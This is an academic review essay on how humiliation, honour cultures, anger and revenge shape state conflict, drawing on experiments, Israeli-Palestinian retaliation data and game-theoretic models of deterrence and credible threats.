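A humiliation is usually a single event, unlike a status deficit, which can last for decades. Barnhart's *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017) argues that public humiliations call a state's image into question and so make it more likely to reassert its status. It can do this by attacking a third party instead of the state that humiliated it. Barnhart traces later French conquests in Africa to France's defeat in the Franco-Prussian War. Germany was too strong to attack again soon, but a victory elsewhere could still show that France was a great power.

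France's conquests in Africa after its defeat in 1870 most clearly separate humiliation from revenge, because the peoples it conquered had done nothing to it in that war. But other states also took territory in Africa without having lost a war, so France's defeat cannot be the only reason for its expansion. Defeat by a strong neighbour also gives a calculating government good reason to look for weaker targets. It would be safer to infer that humiliation causes expansion if humiliated great powers expanded more than equally strong powers with the same opportunities.

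Humiliation does not always lead to fighting. The introduction to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XXIII 48*, on Barnhart's later book, summarises her view that humiliated states often withdraw to recover. Some later return to fight, while others accept their lower position, and it seems hard to predict which. Theories of fear that allow for both fight and flight have the same weakness. *Political Polarization and Responses to Status Threats in Great Power Politics* (2026) proposes that a declining power's response depends on how polarised it is. On this account, a united country can gather the resources to reassert its status, while a deeply polarised one can feasibly respond only by retaliating.

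Experiments can isolate the effect of humiliation. In *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences* (2022), Masterson used survey and laboratory experiments in which a humiliation carried over into unrelated decisions. Because an unrelated slight gives people no information about an opponent's strength or intentions, any change in their willingness to fight must come from the humiliation itself. He argues that it alters their preferences in a way that shrinks the bargaining range. However, what participants endorse in a study is weak evidence of what a cabinet will do. In *Toward a Psychology of Humiliation in Asymmetric Conflict* (2017), McCauley warns that research on humiliation has barely begun, and that humiliation between groups may differ from humiliation between individuals. He also predicts that powerful countries will feel humiliated by terrorists they cannot find or reach,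 because they cannot retaliate.

### Southern presidents and the descendants of herders

Psychologists use the term "culture of honour" for a set of values that encourages people to answer threats and insults with violence. In the best-known explanation, by Nisbett and Cohen, these values arose among herders, who benefit from a reputation for violence because a herd is far easier to steal than a field of wheat. Such values could persist after herding ended, which lets researchers study honour without relying on what leaders say about their motives.

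The American South is a much-studied example of an honour culture, and a third of US presidents grew up there. In *Honor and War* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey compared these presidents with the others. They could not simply count disputes, because opponents may avoid provoking a president known to be touchy, so their model predicts what happens once a dispute is under way. A leader who cares more about a reputation for resolve should be more likely to use force, have longer and bloodier disputes, and win more often, because he holds out when others would give way.

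The record since 1816 fits this account. ScienceBlog reports that Southern presidents were more likely to use force, resist withdrawal and achieve victory. Dafoe and Caughey used permutation tests to judge whether chance could explain the differences. They repeatedly reassigned the label "Southern" among the presidents and counted how often a gap as large as the real one appeared.

The Southern presidents, a third of the total, number only about fourteen, however many disputes there were. They also differed from the others in ways besides their attitude to insults. Several served before the Civil War, when a wish for new slave territory could have made a Southerner such as James Polk more willing to fight Mexico, and several more served after 1963, when the United States was far stronger. The comparison also does not separate honour from reputation, since a Southern president might stand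 firm because he thinks it will deter others or because he would be ashamed not to.

Cao, Enke and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (2022). They measured how much 1,127 historical ethnic groups had depended on herding. A group's score was the share of its living that came from animals, counted only if its main animal was a herd animal such as sheep, cattle or camels. The average was 14 per cent. About a third of the groups scored below 5 per cent, and only about one in twenty scored above 50.

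Groups that relied more on herding had more folklore about vengeance, punishment and violence. In a smaller set of 60 groups, those that relied more on herding were more likely to regard violence as morally acceptable. Cao and colleagues then used languages to match the historical groups to people alive today, and compared groups living in the same country. Those with more herding in their past had more conflicts, more deaths and longer periods of fighting. In a global survey, people from districts with more herding ancestry were more willing to take revenge and to punish unfair treatment. This measure covers retaliation for physical harm as well as for insults.

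Modern conflict cannot have caused ancient herding, but the climate and terrain that largely determined where people herded may affect conflict in other ways. Dry land can mean drought, poverty, disputes over grazing and a distant government, and any of these could cause violence without a code of honour. Comparing groups within a country removes differences between national governments but leaves many local differences. A revised version, *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* (2025), adds that herders' descendants are more likely to take part in conflicts motivated by retaliation. This is more direct evidence of revenge, but people in places with more fighting also have more to avenge. Much of this violence is between groups within a country, so it is better evidence about feuds and civil wars than about one government's decision to attack another.

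### For its own sake, or for what it buys

Scholars broadly agree that leaders care about status and reputation, but disagree about whether leaders value them for their own sake or for the deference, security and wealth they bring. If leaders value them as a means to those benefits, a decision-maker with no pride would pursue them too, and might refuse to look weak, as language models in simulated crises have done. If leaders value them for their own sake, removing feelings such as pride should remove the motive.

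Lebow leans towards the view that leaders value honour for its own sake. In 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II described Austria's quarrel with Serbia as a duel in which he was Austria's second. In 1918 Admiral Tirpitz and General Ludendorff wanted a last battle on German soil to uphold the country's honour, though they did not expect to win it. Lebow also notes that the initiators lost eight of the nine wars that drew in most of the great powers, and he thinks that leaders in pursuit of honour ignore warnings. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group includes only wars that drew in many states, often against the initiator, and so leaves out initiators who won quickly.

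Dafoe and colleagues think the debate over whether states value reputation for itself or for its benefits is largely futile. A government that sacrifices money or security for its reputation may expect to benefit from that reputation later. One that makes a disastrous choice may have chosen sensibly given the information it had. Even a suicidal attack doesn't prove that a state valued its reputation for itself, because the state may have gained from being known as one that would carry out such a threat.

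They are right about the evidence people usually offer, but the two views make different predictions when the benefits disappear. A leader who wants a reputation for its usefulness should care less about it when he does not expect to face the same opponent again. Several findings that Dafoe and colleagues review fit this prediction. Sechser found that states resist threats more when the challenger is nearby, powerful or has a history of aggression, and so is likely to come back. Walter found that governments have more reason to resist one separatist group when many others might follow. Dafoe found that leaders' conduct differs early in their time in office, when they have more future disputes ahead of them. These results show that usefulness matters, but not that leaders would stop caring about reputation if it were no longer useful.

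Another test is whether a leader goes to great lengths to answer a slight that nobody else will ever hear of, since he cannot be doing that for his rank or reputation. In the missile crisis, by contrast, Kennedy at least seems to have minded being seen to yield more than yielding, because his concession over the missiles in Turkey was private. One could also look for cases in which a state can have the symbol without the benefits, or the reverse. If a government turned down a better trade deal because it came with a lesser title, that would be hard to explain on instrumental grounds. Masterson's experiments come closest to a clean test, since fighting over an unrelated matter does nothing to repair the original slight.

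Researchers also disagree about whether fighting for a reputation works. Studies of crisis documents by Hopf, Mercer and Press found little sign that leaders judge an opponent's resolve by its past behaviour. If they are right, governments have fought for a reputation that does not exist, but this would not make the motive intrinsic. The governments may have been mistaken, and a mistaken belief should give way to evidence, but pride would not. Dafoe and colleagues doubt the finding because officials rarely write down what everyone in the room already knows. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth* adds that reputation matters most before a crisis, when a government is deciding whether to issue a challenge, because once the crisis begins it can watch what its opponent does. Argentina's foreign minister, speaking about the Falklands War of 1982, did judge Britain by its past, citing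 a history of retreats going back to Suez in 1956, but Britain fought.

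## Anger, revenge and cycles of retaliation

A person may retaliate against someone who has harmed him even if he has no code of honour and no audience to impress. Anger arises when he blames someone for a harm, and it strengthens his desire to punish them. If he does, the target may become angry at being harmed and retaliate in turn. The cycle can stop at any point. The victim may decide the harm was an accident, or feel angry but do nothing, and the target may accept the punishment as deserved.

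### From disappointment to retaliation

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, turn an old idea from psychology, that frustration leads to aggression, into a model. They define frustration as the shortfall between the payoff a person expected at the start and the best payoff he can still get. In the simplest version of the model, he then acts to maximise

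own payoff − θ × frustration × the other's payoff

where θ (zero or more) measures how prone he is to anger. Someone who is not frustrated cares only about his own payoff. For someone who is, everything the other person receives counts as a loss.

Take an ultimatum game over 10 units, with a responder who expected 5 and is offered 2. The best he can still get is 2, so his frustration is 3. Accepting gives him 2 and leaves the proposer with 8, which is worth 2 − (θ × 3 × 8), or 2 − 24θ. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and is worth 0. He therefore rejects if θ is greater than 1/12. The same calculation gives the threshold for other offers and expectations:

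| Offer | Rejects if he expected 5 and θ exceeds | Rejects if he expected 3 and θ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.21 | never |
| 4 | 0.67 | never |

A responder who expected only 2 would accept 2, however short-tempered he was. As Battigalli and his co-authors put it, the more resigned someone is to a low payoff, the less prone he is to aggression. If this carries over to states, a government that expects border raids should react less angrily to one than a government that thought its border was quiet. Failed negotiations would also be more dangerous if they had raised hopes of peace.

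Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, ran an experiment in which the first player could either share $20 or grab an extra $10 at the second player's expense. After a grab, the second player could accept what was left, between $1 and $5 depending on the game, or give it up so that both got nothing. When no messages were allowed, 65 per cent of second players punished a grab when doing so cost them $1, 38 per cent when it cost $3 and 8 per cent when it cost $5. Angry people evidently still consider how much punishment will cost them. But first players also grabbed far more often in the games where punishment was expensive, so second players had more reason to expect a grab. If people are less angry about what they expect, as this theory holds, those second players would also have been less angry.

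The simplest version of the model leaves out blame, so a handyman who hits his own thumb with a hammer may take out his frustration on a blameless apprentice. Battigalli and colleagues therefore offer two alternatives. In one, a person blames others only to the extent that he would have been better off had they chosen differently. In the other, his blame depends on what he thinks they intended, so he blames someone less if that person probably meant to treat him well. Blount found that people accept lower offers from a random process than from a person, which favours the versions with blame. The version based on intentions would also explain why a government may react mildly to shelling from another state if it attributes the attack to a rogue officer.

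### Can one angry state cause a war?

Fearon's bargaining model can include this kind of anger, and the result differs from that of a fixed taste for fighting. Suppose, as before, that war is worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B. After a past provocation, each side places a weight on the other's payoff equal to θ times its own frustration. These weights, a for A and b for B, stay fixed during the negotiations. A now needs a share of at least 0.50 + 0.25a/(1 + a), and B concedes at most 0.75 − 0.25b/(1 + b).

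| A's weight on B's payoff (a) | B's weight on A's payoff (b) | A needs at least | B concedes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

A's anger alone cannot eliminate the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, however strong it is. A share of 0.75 for A leaves B exactly as badly off as war would, and A avoids the cost of fighting. The range disappears only when a multiplied by b is more than 1, which requires anger on both sides. One side's anger of this kind makes the terms harsher, but enough of it on both sides makes war unavoidable. A counter-retaliation that angers the original offender can therefore be more dangerous than the first blow.

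That conclusion depends on A not caring how B loses. If A wants to be the one who inflicts the loss, or wants B to suffer in battle, no transfer of territory will satisfy it. A then values the fighting itself, and one sufficiently vengeful state is again enough to cause a war. Whether a harsh settlement can satisfy anger therefore depends on what people seeking revenge want.

### What revenge is for

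*Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) reports that revenge is a factor in 10 to 20 per cent of homicides worldwide. The paper argues that the desire for revenge comes from a mental system that evolved because it deterred people from doing harm, although therapists have often treated that desire as a disorder.

Suppose an aggressor gains 2 by doing something that makes his victim lose 1. If the victim retaliates with a harm greater than 2, the aggressor ends up worse off than if he had not attacked. Retaliation comes too late to prevent the first harm, and it deters another only if the aggressor connects it with what he did and expects the victim to respond the same way next time. Onlookers can draw the same conclusion, so one act of revenge may discourage people who have not yet attacked. Over many generations, people disposed to retaliate would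 have suffered fewer harms and left more descendants.

Retaliation works this way only if it is selective. McCullough and his co-authors cite Molm's analysis of five laboratory studies in which pairs of people could reward or punish each other over 250 rounds. Pairs who punished in response to punishment rewarded each other more, while pairs who punished regardless of what the other had done rewarded each other less. In the theory, a second system, for forgiveness, restrains revenge when the relationship is valuable and the offender seems unlikely to repeat the harm.

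In one published reply, critics object that people seeking revenge are little influenced by whether it will deter anyone. A good deal of evidence supports them. Drivers retaliate against strangers they will never meet again. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, people paid to punish selfish group members even though groups changed after every round, so the punishers could not benefit if those members behaved better later.

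Both claims can be true, because one is about why the desire for revenge exists and the other is about what the avenger wants. The taste for sugar presumably evolved because sugar supplies energy, but people eat it because it tastes good, even when they don't need the energy. Similarly, a person may want an offender to suffer without thinking about the future, even though the desire evolved because it prevented future harm. McCullough and colleagues accept that much modern revenge deters nobody, and explain this by supposing that our ancestors met fewer people they would never see again.

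This reconciliation makes the theory hard to disprove, because revenge that responds to deterrence supports it and revenge that does not can be explained as a relic of ancestral conditions. More specific predictions are easier to test. For example, victims should retaliate more when others are watching, and some studies find that they do. In one, the presence of a third person doubled the chance that an argument between two men in the street would turn violent. Other studies find no effect of observers, and a wish to save face would explain the positive results just as well.

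In war, what the avenger wants to achieve matters more than where the desire for revenge came from. A government that retaliates to deter should stop when its advisers show that retaliation provokes more attacks, but the same evidence gives no reason to stop to a government that wants the enemy to suffer. The evolutionary theory gives little guidance on which motive is more common, since McCullough and his co-authors model individuals and take no position on whether the same psychology governs conflict between groups.

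### What avengers want

*The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (APS Observer, 2011) describes experiments by Mario Gollwitzer that bear on whether a transfer could satisfy people who want revenge. Participants earned raffle tickets with a partner, who then took almost all of them. When given a chance to cut the partner's tickets, about 60 per cent took full advantage of it. Many also sent the partner a message about the unfairness, and received a reply that Gollwitzer's team had written. Some replies acknowledged that the partner's selfishness had provoked the retaliation, and others were indignant. Participants who took revenge were more satisfied than those who didn't only when they received the acknowledgement.

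The partner's loss alone therefore did not satisfy these avengers, which is evidence against the assumption that A cares only about B's payoff. But they did not seem to want suffering for its own sake. An acknowledgement mattered to them, and a state can offer one without fighting. The experiment does not show that an apology would have satisfied people who had not yet retaliated, because everyone who received one had already retaliated.

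People who take revenge may also be wrong about how it will make them feel. In an experiment by Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, groups of four could invest in a common pot, and one member, whom the researchers secretly controlled, kept his money and shared in everyone else's. Some participants could pay to punish him. They felt worse afterwards than those who had no chance to punish, and ten minutes later they were brooding about him more. Other participants, who only imagined punishing him, expected it to feel better than it did. Losing a dollar to a stranger is very different from a national grievance, but if leaders make the same mistake, they overestimate the value of revenge when they decide on war, and the war will disappoint them even if they win.

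### Escalation without ill will

Children who have been hitting each other often both say that the other hit harder. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) found in *Two Eyes for an Eye* that both may be honestly reporting what they felt. Six pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's finger through a device that measured force. The experimenters told each person to press exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38 per cent on each turn, enough to increase it about thirteenfold in eight turns.

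To find out why, the team asked 12 other people to reproduce a force that a machine had applied to their finger. They consistently pressed too hard with their other hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the machine. Shergill and his colleagues' explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and subtracts part of them, so a force that people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force applied by something else.

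The participants in this experiment did not need to be angry to escalate, and they were all trying to be fair. The mechanism depends on the sense of touch, which governments do not use to judge the force of their air strikes, so it cannot explain escalation between states. At most, the experiment shows that a consistent bias in measuring harm is enough to make a policy of exact reciprocity escalate.

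People do seem to have such a bias about revenge. Arlene Stillwell and her colleagues asked people to recall one occasion when they had taken revenge and one when someone had taken revenge on them. APS Observer reports that people thought their own revenge had restored fairness but that the revenge taken on them had gone too far. Each person's two accounts were of different events, so people may have remembered their most justified revenge and their worst mistreatment. The evidence would be better if both parties had described the same quarrel.

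Combined with the frustration model, Stillwell's finding suggests how a feud keeps going. The avenger thinks the two sides are even and expects peace. The target thinks he has suffered more than he deserved and strikes back. The avenger did not expect this, so he is frustrated, and he sees the new blow as unprovoked. Anger in the model requires surprise, and each round provides it. If both sides expected every blow, the model would predict no anger, though they might go on fighting for other reasons.

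### The fear of being hit back

In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) let people avenge a punishment. Each member of a group of four received 20 units and decided how many to put into a common project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 to each member, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each member earned the most by contributing nothing. Members could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In a final stage, those who had been punished could pay to reduce their punishers' earnings.

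In the sessions where groups changed every round, people retaliated after 25 per cent of 136 punishments. Just over half of these replies matched the punishment exactly and 13 per cent were harsher, so only about 3 per cent of all punishments led to a harsher reply. This differs greatly from the steady escalation in Shergill's experiment, though Nikiforakis allowed only one reply, which cost money.

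The threat of retaliation had a larger effect on people who might otherwise have punished. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), the published version of the study, reports that cooperative people became less willing to punish those who contributed nothing. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than when nobody could punish.

The size of the effect on cooperation is less certain. The 2004 paper reports that average contributions in the changing groups rose by only 5 per cent when punishment and counter-punishment were possible, but its separate figures for the three sessions imply a rise of about 40 per cent, from 3.6 units to 5.0. In a control session where nobody could retaliate, contributions rose by 51 per cent, from a higher start of 6.9. The trend over time differed more clearly, with contributions declining only when people could retaliate.

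Later experiments suggest that people can avoid feuds. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, let participants' actions determine the number of punishment rounds. Participants recognised that a feud could break out and adopted strategies that prevented it. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not members could punish those who had punished them.

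States, similarly, may not punish an aggressor if they expect reprisals, so the absence of a feud is poor evidence that nobody is angry. Doing nothing avoids a cycle of retaliation but leaves the aggressor free to continue.

### Israelis and Palestinians

Researchers can follow attacks and replies day by day in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and two well-known studies disagree about who retaliates. In *The Cycle of Violence?*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) tested whether deaths on one side helped to predict later deaths on the other during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. Israeli forces killed more Palestinians after Palestinians had killed Israelis, but Jaeger and Paserman found no such pattern in the other direction.

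*Both Sides Retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict* (Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher, 2010) found the same Israeli response, but it used a longer run of data and also counted rockets fired from Gaza, most of which kill nobody. Rocket fire rose sharply after Israelis killed Palestinians. Palestinians also became more likely to kill at least one Israeli, although the number of Israelis they killed did not rise.

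The disagreement is mostly about what to count. Deaths measure only successful attacks, and a much stronger army can turn a decision to retaliate into deaths far more reliably than a militant group can. Suppose that militants normally attempt 5 attacks a week, attempt 10 in the week after an Israeli strike, and kill someone in one attempt out of ten. Their attempts have doubled, but the expected number of deadly attacks has risen only from 0.5 to 1, which is easy to miss amid normal weekly variation. An attack inside Israel may also take weeks to prepare, and militants have good reason to make its timing unpredictable. Rockets are quicker to use, so they are a better measure of the wish to respond.

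For these reasons, Haushofer and his colleagues have the stronger argument about whether Palestinians retaliated. Their results are also evidence against the idea that killing militants reduces attacks in the short run, since rocket fire increased. But a statistical link between one side's violence and the other's does not prove that the first caused the second. For example, Israeli forces might kill Palestinians in an operation against rocket crews, while the crews fire more because a battle is already under way. Neither study covers the war that began in October 2023.

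It is also impossible to tell from a record of attacks alone whether anger was behind them. A commander who calmly answers every attack to deter the next would leave the same pattern as one seeking revenge. Telling them apart would require cases in which retaliation clearly could not deter, or evidence that retaliation became less likely as tempers cooled while the military situation stayed the same.

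Haushofer and his colleagues suggest that each side underestimates how much of the other's violence is a response to its own. Stillwell found the same mismatch between avengers and their targets. The mismatch makes a ceasefire harder to reach, because a side that thinks its enemy will attack regardless sees no benefit in holding its own fire.

### Vengeful publics

Leaders who take states to war need the public's support, though they may not share its anger. In *War and Revenge*, Rachel Stein (2015) argues that some publics are more vengeful than others, meaning that more of their members believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer. She uses the death penalty as a sign of a vengeful public, and finds that democracies that keep it are significantly more likely to start conflicts than those that have abolished it.

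Because the measure comes from outside foreign policy, Stein does not infer a taste for revenge from the wars she wants to explain. But countries that keep capital punishment can differ in other ways from those that have abolished it. The democracies of western Europe, which have abolished it, also live among allies under American protection. The United States, which has kept it, has far greater means of using force abroad. Laws can also differ from public opinion, as when legislators abolish executions that most voters still support. The evidence would be stronger if countries became less warlike after their publics became less vengeful, while their neighbours and military power stayed the same.

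Evidence about individuals fits Stein's account. APS Observer describes a study in which Cheryl Kaiser and her colleagues asked people, early in 2001, how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel that people get what they deserve," then returned to the same people after the attacks of 11 September. Those who had believed more strongly in a just world were more distressed and had a greater desire for revenge. The attacks cannot have produced this belief, because Kaiser's team measured it beforehand. People seem to differ, even before an injustice occurs, in how much it will make them want to retaliate.

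In survey experiments about China's maritime disputes, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues found that provocation could increase Chinese respondents' support for a forceful response (*Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, 2022). This runs against the usual logic of deterrence, in which a show of strength makes the other side more cautious. A foreign navy might persuade Chinese officials that it is willing to fight while making Chinese citizens less willing to let those officials back down.

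Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, and people living under an authoritarian government may give the answer that sounds patriotic, which would inflate overall support for force. This is less likely to explain a difference between randomly assigned groups, unless a provocation also makes people more anxious to sound patriotic.

### Do leaders follow public anger or stir it up?

In Stein's account, leaders cannot make a public vengeful at will, because beliefs about punishment change slowly. But they can present a war as the punishment of a wrongdoer, and this works better where more people think wrongdoers should suffer. Leaders who want a war for other reasons can therefore use this argument to win support in some countries but not in others.

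Governments can also influence how angry the public becomes about a particular event. Bismarck used the Ems telegram to do this to the French public. At home, officials may be the main source of information about a collision at sea, and can describe it as an accident or an attack. Because people assign blame according to what they think the other side intended, that description may affect their anger more than the damage does. Governments have much less influence over anger at events the public saw for itself, such as the attacks of 11 September.

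In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) tested how Chinese citizens react to what their government says. Citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague, tough talk even when no action followed, and also approved more when the government justified restraint as a way to succeed later. So a government facing an angry public may be able to satisfy it without fighting.

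These findings make it hard to accept a leader's claim that public anger left no choice but war. Like exaggerated anger, such claims can win a leader better terms, and they can serve as an excuse afterwards. They are most believable when the leader has already committed himself to punishing the enemy, because by then the pressure is real, even though he helped to create it.

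## How emotions can make threats and promises credible

People usually become angry after someone has harmed them, but if others can predict the anger, it may prevent the harm. That would solve a problem Schelling analysed, which is that people generally have little reason to believe a threat that would hurt its maker to carry out. Suppose a small country warns a larger neighbour that it will stop all trade if the neighbour seizes a disputed island, and that losing the trade would hurt the small country more than losing the island. Once the island has gone, stopping trade only adds to the loss. The neighbour can work this out in advance, so it ignores the warning.

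Promises have the same weakness, which is the source of Fearon's commitment problem. For example, rebels will refuse to trade their weapons for an amnesty if they expect the government to break its word once they have disarmed.

Schelling's remedy is to give up the freedom to back down. In *How the Mind Works*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1997) describes a buyer who values a car at $20,000 and makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 including the lost bet, so he would rather walk away, and a dealer who can still make a profit at $16,000 has to accept. Promises work the same way. A company benefits from being open to lawsuits because others are more willing to lend it money if they can sue it.

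Courts can rarely hold states to their word. *Why do people keep their promises?* (Del Corral, 2015) reviews two other things that can make commitments credible: reputation and social emotions. Concern for reputation works best when people expect further dealings, so emotions should matter most when there may be none.

In 1987, the economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Robert Frank, in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, developed the idea that emotions can make threats and promises credible. Anger makes threats credible because an angry person wants to punish whoever harmed him, even if he loses something by it. Guilt and affection make promises credible because they give a person a reason to keep his word after he has got what he wanted. Frank gives the example of blushing, which may expose a lie and embarrass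 the liar, but people find it easier to trust someone they know blushes.

Frank also applied the idea to love, as Pinker recounts. A landlord and a tenant both invest in a flat, and each would lose if the other ended the arrangement for a better one, so they sign a lease that is expensive to break. Couples had to solve the same problem before there were marriage laws. Someone who stays because of a love he did not choose is a safer partner than someone who has calculated that he is unlikely to do better.

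These emotions can make threats and promises credible without being irresistible. *Promises and Conventions* models people who weigh what they would gain from a lie against the harm it would do to others, and finds that a preference for not lying gives them a partial commitment device. Someone for whom guilt is as bad as losing 3 units will keep a promise if breaking it would gain him 2, but not if it would gain him 5.

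### A deterrence game

A challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to yield or retaliate.

| What happens | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 10 |
| Attack, and the defender yields | 4 | 6 |
| Attack, and the defender retaliates | −5 | 2 |

After an attack, a calm defender gets 6 from yielding and 2 from retaliating, so he yields. The challenger foresees this and attacks. If anger makes retaliation worth 5 more to the defender than its material payoff, retaliating is worth 7 to him and he retaliates. A challenger who knows about his temper therefore doesn't attack, and the defender keeps his 10 without being provoked.

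The defender's anger gives him a reason to fight only if someone attacks him. He still prefers peace, worth 10, to a satisfying revenge, worth 7. His anger therefore differs from the fixed taste for fighting in the bargaining model, where a state has a reason to fight whatever its opponent does.

The challenger may not know whether the defender is angry or calm. If he puts the probability that the defender is angry at r, the expected value of attacking is 4(1 − r) − 5r, or 4 − 9r. He therefore holds back if r is more than 4/9. A calm defender also benefits from this doubt, as long as nobody attacks him.

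Attacks may still happen by accident, as when a local commander misreads his orders. If the probability of this is e, the angry defender's average material payoff, leaving out any satisfaction he takes in revenge, is 10(1 − e) + 2e, or 10 − 8e. If e is 0.1, for example, he gets 9.2. The calm defender gets 6, because the challenger always attacks him, so anger leaves the defender materially better off only if e is below one half.

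Here the defender gains at the challenger's expense, since their payoffs add up to 10 whether the challenger stays at home or attacks a defender who yields. If accidents happen, the total falls to 10 − 13e. Emotions that back promises can do more good, because they allow exchanges that would not otherwise happen.

### When anger deters

Anger can deter an attack only if the challenger knows about it beforehand. Argentina's foreign minister had noted Britain's history of retreats, and in 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, which fought to recover them. Pinker repeats Frank's remark that for what the war cost, Britain could have given every islander a Scottish castle and a lifetime pension. If pride or anger made the British willing to pay so much, it didn't deter the invasion, because Argentina learned of that willingness only after seizing the islands.

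Anger must also be hard to fake, since a calm defender would like to look angry and get the same protection. Suppose one defender in five is really angry and looks it. A challenger who meets an angry-looking defender will hold back only if more than 4/9 of the defenders who look angry really are, which requires that fewer than about 31 per cent of calm defenders can fake anger convincingly.

Pinker thinks the body makes anger hard to fake. Real anger uses facial muscles that people cannot easily control, and it causes flushing and trembling, which depend on the same systems that run the heart and circulation. He admits this theory is unproven, and some actors produce these signs by making themselves feel the emotion. He also suggests that businesses still pay for face-to-face meetings because people want to see what makes the other side sweat. Governments communicate largely through written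 statements and diplomats, which reveal much less, so a leader's anger is probably easier to fake than a neighbour's.

Even visible and genuine anger deters less well if the wrong acts set it off. Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, describe an emotion as a bet on the response that worked best on average for our ancestors. A person who fears a stalker needs less evidence than usual before he reacts, so he catches more real threats but also has more false alarms. If an angry defender makes similar mistakes and retaliates half the time when nobody has attacked, restraint no longer guarantees the challenger's safety, and the probability of anger needed to deter him rises from 0.44 to 0.62. If the angry defender always retaliates, whether or not anyone has attacked, the challenger has nothing to gain by holding back.

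A challenger may also try to avoid arousing anger by taking a little at a time. Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence on this. One player could share $20 or grab an extra $10, and in one version had to choose to grab twice before the second player could respond. Second players rated their anger at 3.2 out of 10 after the first grab and 5.4 after the second, compared with 4.6 in the version with only one grab. Their anger seems to have built up, so small steps may only postpone the reaction. However, they gave these ratings at the end of the session, when they were no longer playing.

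Finally, the opponent must be someone punishment can deter. If hatred makes an attack worth an extra 6 to the challenger, he will attack even a defender who is certain to retaliate. Anger then leaves the defender with 2, when he could have had 6 by yielding. Such opponents have the same effect on his average payoff as accidents, so a defender who meets them more than half the time would be better off calm.

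### Why visibility decides which tempers survive

If natural selection produced anger because it deters, angry people must have done better than the calm people who lived among them. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study this, in which people do whatever satisfies their preferences but their material payoffs determine how many descendants they leave. A preference that makes someone act against his material interest can still spread if it changes how others treat him. Güth and Yaari used the approach to explain how a taste for reciprocity could survive when other people know who has it.

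The deterrence game shows why it matters whether challengers can recognise anger. If they cannot, they have to treat all defenders alike. While fewer than 4/9 of defenders are angry, challengers attack everybody, and calm defenders get 6 while angry ones get 2. Once more than 4/9 are angry, challengers leave everybody alone, so the angry defenders protect the calm ones too. An accidental attack then reduces a calm defender's payoff from 10 to 6, but an angry defender's from 10 to 2. Calm defenders do better in both cases, so anger dies out. If challengers can always recognise anger, angry defenders do better as long as accidents happen less than half the time.

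Real challengers presumably recognise a defender's temper some of the time. The table shows how often they must recognise it for angry defenders to do better than calm ones.

| Chance of an accidental attack | If fewer than 4/9 of defenders are angry | If more than 4/9 are angry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 50% | any amount |
| 10% | more than 56% | more than 11% |
| 25% | more than 67% | more than 33% |
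| 50% | never | never |

Anger therefore has trouble getting started, but once it is common it can survive even if it is much harder to recognise. The first angry defenders get no benefit from the reputation of others, so they deter challengers only if challengers can recognise them individually. Later, challengers hold back when in doubt, so anger can survive as long as they can identify enough of the calm defenders.

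*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, reaches more general conclusions about a broad class of two-player games. When people can see one another's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient. When they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that neither player could raise his material payoff by changing only his own strategy. For most outcomes, these results also hold when people see preferences almost always or almost never. Peace in the deterrence game is a Nash equilibrium because a threat that nobody tests does not reduce the defender's payoff. Hidden anger fails in that game only because accidents sometimes make the defender carry out his threat.

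*Emotions as strategic signals* criticises the game theory behind Frank's account, arguing that Frank has to rely on the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", in which people stick to a disposition to cooperate even when they would benefit from cheating, and that critics have refuted this idea. The problem is most serious in the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating brings a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Someone who wants only the highest payoff will cheat, and if guilt makes him prefer to cooperate, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The problem is less serious for the angry defender, because he wants to retaliate more than anything else when the moment comes. In his case, the theory requires only that people really have such preferences and that others can detect them.

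### Do people believe angry faces?

Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe an experiment they ran with Pinker to test whether anger makes a threat more believable. People proposed how to divide a dollar in an online ultimatum game. Before deciding, each saw a written demand and a short video of the other player, played by an actress with either an angry or a neutral face. People offered her more if she looked angry when she refused to accept less than 70 per cent, but her expression made no difference to their offers when she demanded half.

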